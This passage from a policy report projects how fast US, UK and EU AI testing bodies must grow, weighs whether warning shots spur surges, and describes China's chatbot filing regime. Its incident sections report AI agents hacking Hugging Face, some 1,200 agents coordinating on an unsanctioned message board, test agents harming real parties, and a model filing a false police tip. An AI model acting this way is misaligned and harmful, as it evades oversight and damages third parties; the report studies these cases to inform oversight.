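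Both rates are continuous, so each is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. A budget that grows 1.8-fold a year has g = ln 1.8, or about 0.59. Subtracting ordinary percentages instead can make the answer years too short.

### The American, British and European cases

The American centre had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, and IFP estimates that it needs $84 million for the work it already has. The administration has requested $27 million, a 1.8-fold increase. If Congress granted the same proportional increase three times in a row, the budget would rise to $27 million, $49 million and then $87 million. If the requirement stayed at $84 million, the gap would close in about 2.9 years (ln 5.6 / ln 1.8).

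If the requirement grows 1.5-fold a year, the gap takes about 9.4 years to close. Subtracting the growth rates, 80 percent minus 50 percent, would wrongly give 5.7 years. Funding would take 3.8 years to reach $136 million, the middle estimate of what a stronger American regime would cost, if that cost stays fixed, and 12.1 years if it grows at that rate.

Congress has not granted even the first of these increases, and the gap will never close if funding stays flat. The current stopgap law expires on 11 December and negotiations are still under way, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

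For Britain and the EU, the fairest comparison is with the technical staff (evaluators plus embedded staff) in the low, middle and high requirements, which is 33, 150 and 630 people. These figures are for the United States, but a British or European body that wanted to oversee the same developers would have much the same work to do.

UK AISI's technical staff, now about 100, have grown by an average of 83 percent a year since May 2024. Over the latest nine months the annual rate was only 15 percent, though the true rate is probably higher because the published count is a minimum.

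The size of the EU's safety unit is less certain. The Commission says it has more than 40 people, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in late July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71 for the safety and compliance units, with about 40 more posts due across the two during 2027. If the Commission fills all of those posts by the end of 2027, the two units will have grown by about 37 percent a year. The wider AI Office has grown at a similar pace, from about 85 staff in December 2024 (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*) to 140 by mid-2026, or 39 percent a year.

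The table uses 40 people for the EU unit and counts all of them as technical, which is generous. It counts the years from mid-2026, when most of these figures were current, so about half a year has already passed.

| Body today | Growth a year | Requirement | Years to close if the requirement is fixed | Deadlines met | Years to close if it grows 50% a year | Deadlines met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
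| American centre, $15 million | 80% | $84 million | 2.9 | 5, 10 | 9.4 | 10 |
| American centre, $15 million | 0% | $84 million | never | none | never | none |
| UK AISI, 100 technical staff | 15% | 33 (low) | already met | 2, 5, 10 | met, then lost after 4.2 | 2 |
| | 15% | 150 (middle) | 2.9 | 5, 10 | never | none |
| | 15% | 630 (high) | 13.2 | none | never | none |
| UK AISI, 100 technical staff | 83% | 33 (low) | already met | 2, 5, 10 | already met | 2, 5, 10 |
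| | 83% | 150 (middle) | 0.7 | 2, 5, 10 | 2.04 | 5, 10 |
| | 83% | 630 (high) | 3.0 | 5, 10 | 9.3 | 10 |
| EU safety unit, 40 staff | 37% | 33 (low) | already met | 2, 5, 10 | met, then lost after 2.1 | 2 |
| | 37% | 150 (middle) | 4.2 | 5, 10 | never | none |
| | 37% | 630 (high) | 8.8 | 10 | never | none |

A body that is big enough today can still fall behind. Britain has three times the staff of the low requirement, but if its staff keeps growing by 15 percent a year while the requirement grows by 50 percent, it will fall short in about four years. The EU unit has almost no margin. If it starts from Stan's count of 36 rather than 40, it drops below the low requirement in less than a year.

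Pour Demain, an outside group, recommends that the EU have at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, which is close to the middle requirement. At 37 percent growth a year, the safety unit alone would reach 160 in late 2030, but the recommendation covers staff for all general-purpose models, including those that other units supervise.

### How fast the requirement grows

Raising r from zero to 50 percent a year adds more than six years to the American projection. But nobody measures r, and any estimate of it depends on what drives the work.

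Computing power is the most tempting trend to project because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* track it closely. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI finds faster growth in other measures. The record for the largest single data centre grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, and the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year.

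At 2.5-fold a year, none of the gaps in the table would close. On the most favourable reading of the American request, funding would rise from $10 million to $27 million, slightly faster than 2.5-fold, and at that rate the centre would catch up in about 28 years.

But oversight doesn't have to keep pace with computing power. Many of the new chips run more copies of existing models, and test results for one copy apply to all others with the same safeguards. Monitoring how developers use AI agents internally is harder because that use can grow quickly. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month. Inspectors can still work from samples, because a random sample of 1,000 transcripts estimates the failure rate about equally well whether the agents produced a million transcripts or a billion. The sample will miss more individual failures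 if they produced a billion.

Computing is also a small part of what testers spend, at about $5 million of IFP's $84 million. If that part grows 2.5-fold a year and everything else stays flat, the total reaches about $110 million after two years, an average rise of 15 percent a year. After five years it reaches about $567 million, an average rise of 47 percent a year, and most of that pays for computing. Growth in computing power is therefore a poor guide to how much testers will need to spend over two years but a better one over five, unless chips become cheaper fast enough to limit the increase.

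The number of developers probably grows slowly, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Growth from six to ten over five years would be about 11 percent a year.

The breadth of risks grows in jumps. In the middle estimate, adding a fifth risk area raises the total from 300 people to 360, or 20 percent. The EU's list of risks is already broader than the one in that estimate. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, quotes the Commission as including "harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights" alongside weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The AI Office will also supervise AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and that work depends little on the number of frontier models.

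Releases could raise the requirement the most. If the testing work tripled over two years, that alone would increase the middle estimate by 61 percent a year. Adding one new risk area a year and the slow rise in developers would make the requirement roughly double every year, faster than any of these bodies is growing.

A rate of 50 percent a year therefore seems a reasonable middle assumption. It fits a new risk area each year, a slowly growing number of developers and only about 13 percent more testing work from releases. The rate would be too high if developers released models less often or if testers could reuse most of their old tests, as IFP expects. It is probably too low if AI starts to automate AI research.

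### Where the method breaks down

The British series has only four points, so the projection depends heavily on which one it starts from. UK AISI had one technical specialist in June 2023, and its technical staff have grown nearly fivefold a year since then. If that continued, it would pass the high requirement of 630 in about 14 months and have more than 2,000 technical staff within two years, which is implausible.

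Small differences in the growth rates also matter when g and r are close. Rounding Britain's growth from 83 percent to 80 moves the high case from 9.3 years to 10.1, past the ten-year deadline, and nobody knows UK AISI's growth rate to within three percentage points. Most of the "never" entries would not change even with an error of ten points.

Budgets also change in steps. HM Treasury announced £120 million for UK AISI in one go. If the money covers two or three years and staff grow in proportion, the institute would have between about 160 and 190 technical staff, above the current middle requirement. A trend fitted to earlier years could not have predicted this increase, and a trend that included it would wrongly predict a similar one every few years. An American increase could be larger still. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*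 describes a House discussion draft that would authorise, though not appropriate, $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029.

Funding also takes time to turn into trained staff. In August 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer. That would have brought it to about 160, but by mid-2026 the Commission was reporting just over 140. In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Office wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement. If the 40 or so posts due in 2027 belong to that plan, the first will open at least 14 months after the plan was reported. McNeil describes an expansion of 38 people as already happening, but these are probably the same posts, so adding the two figures would double-count them.

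Security clearances lengthen the delay for some recruits. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* notes that British vetting can prevent experts who haven't lived in the country long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings.

### One step with a year's delay

The American case looks different if funding rises in a single step. If the president requests $84 million for fiscal 2028 in the next budget, as IFP recommends, and Congress grants it on time, the money will arrive in October 2027. If the centre then takes a year to hire and train people, it will be ready in October 2028, about 22 months from now.

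The smooth projection also passes $84 million in fiscal 2029, but it doesn't allow time for hiring. With the same one-year lag, it passes that level in fiscal 2030. A single large increase is therefore about a year faster than three successive increases, and it just meets a two-year deadline. It would miss that deadline if Congress were as late as it was for fiscal 2026.

If the requirement grows 50 percent a year in the meantime, it reaches about $177 million by October 2028, and the newly equipped centre has less than half of what it needs. It then falls further behind every year until the next budget increase. A government that budgets in steps should therefore request what it will need when its new staff are ready, which in this example is about twice as much.

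### The growth that each deadline demands

Rearranging the formula gives the growth rate a government needs to meet a deadline T years away: g = r + ln(R/C)/T. This rate is more useful than a predicted date because officials can compare it with growth rates that organisations have achieved before.

If the requirement grows 50 percent a year, the American centre would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year to reach IFP's equipped level in two years, or 2.1-fold a year to reach it in five years. The EU unit would have to grow 2.9-fold a year to reach the middle requirement in two years. Britain would need growth of 84 percent a year, which is almost exactly its average since May 2024 but far above its latest measured rate.

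On present trends, the American centre and the EU unit will not be ready in two years for anything beyond modest testing. This holds even if the requirement does not grow, and it doesn't depend on the exact value of r. Britain could be ready if it hires as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025. The five-year projections are much less certain because they depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

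Growth of 3.5-fold a year for two years is possible only in a surge, so the American case depends on whether a crisis or a political decision could produce one and how long it would last. The formula also includes no limit on growth. If a shortage of specialists or of political support cut the American centre's growth from 80 to 60 percent a year, the 9.4 years would become almost 27.

AI tools could work in the other direction by letting each tester do more. If they doubled the centre's output once without changing its growth rate, they would cut the 9.4 years by 3.8. If the requirement stayed fixed, the same doubling would save only 1.2 years. All of these figures cover staff and money but not access to models.

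## Whether a warning shot would bring a rapid surge

The American testing centre needs to grow 3.5-fold each year to be ready in two years. That would take a surge, meaning a rise in capacity much faster than the earlier trend. Many people expect a surge to follow a warning shot, which is a visible AI incident or capability jump that shows the danger before a catastrophe.

That expectation depends on four premises:

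1. A visible event comes before any catastrophe.
2. Leaders see the event as a sign of danger from AI.
3. They respond by building capacity, and not only with gestures, secrecy or a race.
4. The new capacity works in time.

If each premise has a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is about 24 percent (0.7⁴). At 90 percent each, it is 66 percent. Several warning shots would improve the odds, since only one has to bring a working surge. If three events came, each with a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of satisfying the last three premises, and they were independent, the chance of at least one working surge would be 72 percent. But the same leaders would respond to all three with much the same budgets, and each later event would leave less time, so the true figure is lower.

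### Two lessons from the pandemic

The best-known prediction of a surge comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the mood in Washington would change in 2026 or 2027, after frightening demonstrations such as an AI that hacks critical systems or helps novices make biological weapons. As a precedent, he cited early 2020, when the American authorities went from playing down Covid to closing much of the country within weeks, and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars.

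Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew the opposite lesson from the same pandemic in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). He treated Covid as a warning about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He argued that restricting this research should have been far easier than restricting AI, because few people wanted to do the research and little money was at stake. Yet governments kept funding it even after millions of deaths, so Soares saw little reason to expect them to do better with AI.

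Aschenbrenner and Soares both describe the pandemic fairly, but Aschenbrenner looks at how much governments did, and Soares looks at whether they dealt with a possible cause. Oversight capacity involves both kinds of response. Governments can hire testers with emergency money, but stopping a training run means restricting something that powerful companies want to do.

Soares's analogy has a weakness, because nobody has established that the pandemic began in a laboratory. Many leaders therefore never saw it as a warning about laboratory research, so premise 2 failed and premise 3 was never tested. His claim is also slightly out of date. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a new policy. But that was more than five years after the pandemic began, and a similar delay would be much too long if transformative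 AI is near.

The wartime atomic bomb project and the American Covid vaccine programme are the usual examples of successful surges. Both had a known goal, existing experts and emergency money. AI oversight has some of the experts and could get the money, but nobody yet knows what would make a much more capable system safe.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a warning shot that quickly gives the government more authority but doesn't settle the outcome. In October 2027, a leaked memo about a misaligned model causes an uproar, and the government joins the developer's leaders on a committee that oversees the project. The committee then has to choose between slowing down and racing a Chinese rival close behind. The scenario has a different ending for each choice.

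### Whether a visible event comes first

A capable enough system might behave well until nobody could stop it, in which case the first visible misbehaviour would be the catastrophe. Developers also use their best models internally for weeks before announcing them, so a serious incident might happen where no official can see it.

The usual reply is that weaker and clumsier systems will misbehave first, and there has been a good deal of evidence for this in 2026. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed over the summer that one of their systems had hacked a third party during testing. The worst known case was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents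 had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident at the institute in which agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. The test was ordinary, but its conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. A failure in 8 percent of runs suggests that early warnings are not especially rare.

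However, incidents are easier to find later than to spot when they happen. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, but the company didn't report it until October (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The public mostly learns of such incidents when a developer discloses them or an outside victim notices, so one that damaged only the developer's own research might stay secret.

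Clumsy systems are also an unreliable source of warnings because developers train away the misbehaviour they can see. If this training removes the visible signs but leaves the underlying tendency, later models will produce fewer warnings without being safer. A year with few warnings after 2026 could therefore mean either that the training worked or that it only hid the tendency.

### Whether leaders see a danger from AI

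Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a jump in hacking capability rather than an accident. IFP argues that the US government was largely unprepared for it despite more than a year of warnings. In the days after Mythos was announced, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called an impromptu meeting with bank chiefs. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had rarely dealt with AI policy but listened to the treasury secretary's concerns about what Mythos could do to finance.

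Leaders took Mythos seriously, but at first largely as a threat to banks. Treating it that way leads to better cyber defences, which are worth having, but not obviously to more people who can test a model for loss of control.

Cyberattacks are an ambiguous warning about AI because a human is usually behind them. In late November an attack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham thought the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools, though investigations were continuing. He also told MPs that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times. But someone has to judge which attacks count as AI-assisted, usually without the attacker saying so. Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*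 (2026) reports that the AI minister advised people that week to open a second bank account.

In UK AISI's letter of 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that AI self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", which no single cyberattack could have shown him. The next day he described a dangerous tipping point and called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as an issue since he took office in July.

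Existing capacity therefore helps make premise 2 true. Britain employed people who could explain a trend to the prime minister and whom he trusted enough to quote. In Washington, Axios reports, Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic with the treasury secretary. A company may be right about a danger, but officials who depend on such reports have to allow for its commercial interests.

Repeated incidents might also dull the alarm. If agents break into somebody's computers every month and little visible harm follows, leaders may come to accept the break-ins as part of using the technology. That hadn't happened by December. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face attack. Legislators then moved from demands to bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills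 on frontier AI, two of which appeared in the first days of December.

### What governments did in 2026

The table pairs each of the main responses with the latest event it could plausibly have followed. Delays are measured from the day the event became public, except for the Hugging Face attack, where they are measured from July.

| Event | Response | Delay | What the government gained |
|---|---|---|---|
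| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | US interagency task force and meeting with bank chiefs, April | Days | None lasting |
| | US testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 5 May | 28 days | Access |
| | Presidential order on early access, 2 June | 56 days | Access, if developers volunteer it |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Voluntary accord between President Trump and six companies, 29 September | 2 to 3 months | None |
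| | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | 2 to 3 months | None known |
| | British budget package with £120 million for UK AISI, 24 October | About 3 months (200 days after Mythos) | Money |
| Anthropic reports misbehaviour by Claude, 9 October | US task force tells developers to report incidents, 9 October | Same day | Access to information, if developers comply |
| | Six companies accept dates for the accord's promises, 3 December | 55 days | None |
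| UK AISI's letter to the prime minister, 29 November | Burnham announces an AI Cabinet committee, 30 November | 1 day | None yet |
| Encryption findings, 30 November | US agencies urge a faster switch to new cryptography, by 3 December | At most 3 days | None |

Three of the ten responses added or might add access, and one added money. None is known to have added permanent staff or new legal authority over developers. Governments did use existing powers, as when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Neither step increased an agency's power.

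Some of the pairings are doubtful. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days before Anthropic's October report, so the report can't have prompted it. The change of prime minister may be a bigger reason for the British money than any incident. The administration's $27 million request for its testing centre, meanwhile, isn't evidence of a weak response to Mythos, because IFP points out that officials prepared it before the model's release.

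The September accord is the clearest example of a gesture, though it may become more than that. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". It had no deadlines for two months, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it still has no penalties.

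The accord's deadlines, announced on 3 December, require SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. By 31 January, they must have minimum internal standards in place and are to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Good auditors could find dangers that a small government centre would miss. But the new capacity consists of company staff and auditors paid by the companies, and the government still needs people who can tell a careful audit from a lenient one.

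Secrecy makes the American response harder to judge. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for records of the framework for reviewing frontier models and received 132 pages, which revealed very little. The National Security Agency may have secretly added dozens of AI specialists since April, in which case the table is too pessimistic. Even then, secrecy would be a problem, because most members of Congress can't fund a need they don't know about.

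Secrecy is easier to defend with encryption, because publishing a weakness before people can repair it would help attackers. On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on certain kinds of lattice cryptography, which was designed to resist quantum computers. Separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use led American officials to urge a faster switch that week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amazon, Apple, Google and other companies joined the call.

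The companies had told the government privately beforehand, and nobody has said how long before, so the quick official reaction is less impressive than it looks. It also added no oversight of AI. The agencies could give useful advice within days because they already knew how to replace weak cryptography and had standards ready. Politicians have more left to do. Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026) reports that the chair of Britain's Commons technology committee was still calling for urgent regulation on 4 December.

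A warning shot can also set governments against each other. When the White House held up UK AISI's access to new models in September, Washington gained some control at Britain's expense, so oversight arguably did not improve overall. The surge Aschenbrenner predicted would have a similar drawback on a larger scale, because he wanted the government project partly to stay ahead of China. A state could hire thousands of people for such a project and assign most of them to making AI more capable.

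### What one year can support

The events of 2026 support a modest version of the surge argument. After shocks of this size, leaders paid attention within days and governments got access to models within weeks. Funding took months where it came at all, and eight months after Mythos no new law had given either government power over developers. Each of these steps also takes longer than the one before it in normal times, which suggests that the shocks mostly moved officials to do what they could without a legislature.

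The American centre needs money above all, and the public record shows no new funding from these events. On 5 May, its access widened from two developers to five. Its budget suggests a staff of 21 to 32, so the number of people per developer would have fallen from 10–16 to 4–6. Without more hiring, the centre has less time for each company's models.

But four or five events in one year can't show that surges don't happen. If each of four warning shots had a one-in-four chance of bringing an American surge, there would be a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) that none did. The events also overlapped, and the same administration responded to all of them, so they provide less evidence than four independent trials would.

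These incidents were also mild by historical standards. None is known to have killed large numbers of people or shut down a national power grid. Aschenbrenner's comparison was with a pandemic, so a year without a comparable disaster doesn't refute him. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. A successful attack of that kind would test his claim much better than these incidents did.

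Budgets haven't had time to change either. American agencies had only begun preparing their fiscal 2028 requests when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the president's request is due in February. If it again includes about $27 million for the testing centre, that will be strong evidence against a surge, since officials will have had most of a year to react. If the amount is near IFP's $84 million, the 2026 events may have had a larger effect than the table shows.

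### Whether the new capacity works in time

Even a determined response can come too late. IFP found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend America's power stations and hospitals, still had no access to the AI model Mythos weeks after its release. The agency had the staff and the mission, but no arrangement for getting the model to the people who needed it.

The Super Intelligence Force has taken longer to decide what it will do. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and one of its leaders is to build a system for developers to give early warning of hacks and other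 failures. Stan (2026) notes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. The reporting system could be valuable. Four months is quick for a government, but it is a large part of the time available if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.

New laws are slower still. The most ambitious of the three American bills, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside developers and let the testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues call its timing its biggest problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it this month, those measures would start in June 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo guessed in August that AI would fully automate coding a month earlier, in May 2028.

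A warning shot can reduce oversight capacity as well as add to it. UK AISI was right to pause its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident, because a tester that endangers the public loses its claim to oversee others. But the pause meant that Britain did less of its most relevant testing for about two months.

Staff also leave during a crisis. Axios reports that the American centre's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was forced out after four days, shortly before the May agreements. By June the national cyber director's head of policy planned to leave, and the cyber director himself was in a dispute with the treasury secretary over who should lead. Emergencies attract senior officials, who then have to agree on who is in charge, and a dispute over that delays a surge by weeks.

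### How preparation decides what a crisis yields

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood coincide, and that these opportunities soon pass. If he is right, most of the work needed for a surge has to happen before the warning shot. Officials in a crisis adopt existing plans, call up people they can reach and use powers they already hold.

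UK AISI's response to its own incident shows the value of a plan. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July, declared an incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering what had happened. The institute could do this because it had people watching its systems and the authority to shut down its own test. No government has an equally clear procedure for an incident inside a private developer.

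Somani and colleagues at the research organisation RAND addressed that gap in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). They distinguish between detecting an incident, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it, and they want governments and developers to agree on the arrangements beforehand. Escalation may be the hardest to arrange. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says nobody has agreed on which signs of AI self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring, and it is starting a project on this with a grant of $875,000. Without agreed signs, a developer and a ministry could spend the first week of an incident disagreeing about whether it was an emergency.

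Hiring staff is the slowest part of responding to a shock, so a reserve of staff would probably help most. Suppose a warning shot comes 18 months before transformative AI and a government immediately starts hiring 60 cleared testers, who take 12 months to arrive. In the remaining six months, they would do 360 tester-months of work. A reserve of 20 people who are already cleared and start after one month would do almost as much, 340 tester-months, and much of that would come in the first year, when the government still has choices to make.

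Such a reserve needn't cost much. If its 20 members trained for ten days a year at IFP's rate of $350,000 per full-time employee, it would cost about $270,000 a year, plus the cost of their clearances. Conflicts of interest would be a bigger problem than money, since many suitable people work for developers and could hardly examine their employer or its rivals. University researchers and testers from other agencies would be safer choices. IFP lists existing American rules that let agencies lend each other staff and bring in outsiders temporarily, though it considers these stopgaps too small to build the centre the country needs.

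The Commerce Department's fund for one-off needs could also pay for a surge before Congress acts, provided someone has decided in advance what to buy. The fund is best suited to buying computing power and contracts with outside laboratories. It is a poor source for permanent salaries because it may be empty the following year.

Powers that a legislature agrees before a crisis save the most time. The SAFE draft would give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, before the rest of the law took effect. The EU AI Office has had the power to restrict or recall a model since August 2026, so it could act in a crisis without new legislation if its small staff could build the case. Britain still relies on requests. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's evaluations. His cybersecurity bill would make operators of essential services report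 serious attacks within 24 hours, but neither the bill nor his requests would let a minister stop a model.

A government could misuse standing emergency powers against a company it dislikes. Short time limits and quick access to a court would reduce that risk without delaying a justified order much.

A stronger objection to this planning is that the next crisis may not be one that governments planned for. Mowshowitz warns that AI will gain capabilities that people weren't considering, and the encryption findings surprised many people. This objection counts against detailed plans for one threat more than against reserves and general powers. A cleared tester can move from biology tools to encryption with some help, and a power to demand a model applies whatever the model can do.

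Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, take this approach with 23 recommendations they call "low-regret", meaning they should be worth adopting under many futures. The Institute for Progress, which published them, also wants the United States to use its existing dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, and wants national AI institutes to build technical capacity for verification together. Inspectors can't develop those methods in the week after an accident, and each government would need time to convince itself that the other couldn't cheat.

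## China's filing regime as a case of review capacity built quickly

China made state review a condition of release within months, without waiting for a serious AI incident to prompt it. A company must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed this process. The regime's value for oversight, and therefore as a model for governments short of time, depends on what the reviewers check.

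### How the rules developed

The regime grew out of rules that took effect in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next short video. The rules covered services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers had to assess their own security and file basic details within ten working days of launch, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Because providers filed after launch, the rules created a register rather than a licensing system.

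In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" extended the filing duty to services that use AI to generate or alter text, sound, images and video. Companies that supply the underlying technology also had to file, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). Baidu therefore filed its Ernie model twice, once for its public app and once for products sold to businesses.

The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Their text mostly repeated the earlier duties, but in practice the Cyberspace Administration began running a second, much stricter filing process for generative AI alongside the old one. One Chinese lawyer wrote, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

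The Measures went from public draft to enforcement in about four months, compared with 63 months for the EU AI Act. The comparison somewhat overstates China's speed advantage, because seven government bodies issued the Measures as administrative rules, while the EU AI Act had to pass through a parliament. An American executive order would be a closer equivalent to the Measures.

Algorithm filing is largely a formality, but in the generative AI filing, officials test the model itself, sometimes over several rounds. Confusing the two greatly overstates how many services the state has examined. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* counted 3,739 generative tools in the algorithm registry in April 2025. Only 346 services had completed the stricter filing by the end of March, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Apps that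 merely call a model that has completed the stricter filing need only register with a local office.

### How one service gets through

A company with a new chatbot starts by testing it against a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. The main pass marks stayed the same. "GB/T" standards are formally voluntary, but this one exists partly to support filing, so a company that ignored it would be unlikely to get approval.

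The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion and promoting pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Another five are commercial, such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least monthly. It also writes 500 or more questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 or more that it should answer. It then draws random samples and scores the results.

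| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of such content |
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
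| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The questions the chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything political.

A chatbot can meet the overall pass mark of 90 percent and still handle a particular risk badly. The standard requires only 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, and fewer on each of the others. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could fail all 25, pass the rest, and score 97.5 percent.

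The company sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its user agreement, data labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also gives officials accounts so that they can test the chatbot before launch. If they don't like how it behaves, the company adjusts the model and tries again. No company formally fails, but a company can spend a long time repeating this process.

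Several Chinese lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise between April and June 2024 gave conflicting accounts of the next step. Some said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said these offices only forwarded documents to Beijing. Some had heard that outside agencies did the testing. In any case, a service completes its filing only with the national regulator. The published list gives the model's name, the company, its location and a filing number, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024), and the company must display the model's name and number in its product.

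Scholars disagree about whether the filing regime amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, reported that lawyers had seen many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews favour Sheehan's view, since officials get access before launch and can keep a service offline.

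### How many services, and how long they wait

All the counts below originate with the regulator. The 2023 and 2024 counts are from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and the total for the end of 2025 is from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The June 2026 figure is from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest figure is from the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

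| Date | Services filed in total |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| March 2025 | 346 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| June 2026 | 988 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

The number of services added each year is a better measure of review capacity than the running total, which would keep rising even if the regulator lost half its reviewers. The total grew by 372 percent in 2024, by 148 percent in 2025, and at an annual rate of 84 percent in the first ten months of 2026. The regulator added 238 services in 2024 and 446 in 2025, an increase of 87 percent. The 497 added in the first ten months of 2026 are equivalent to about 596 a year, a further increase of 34 percent.

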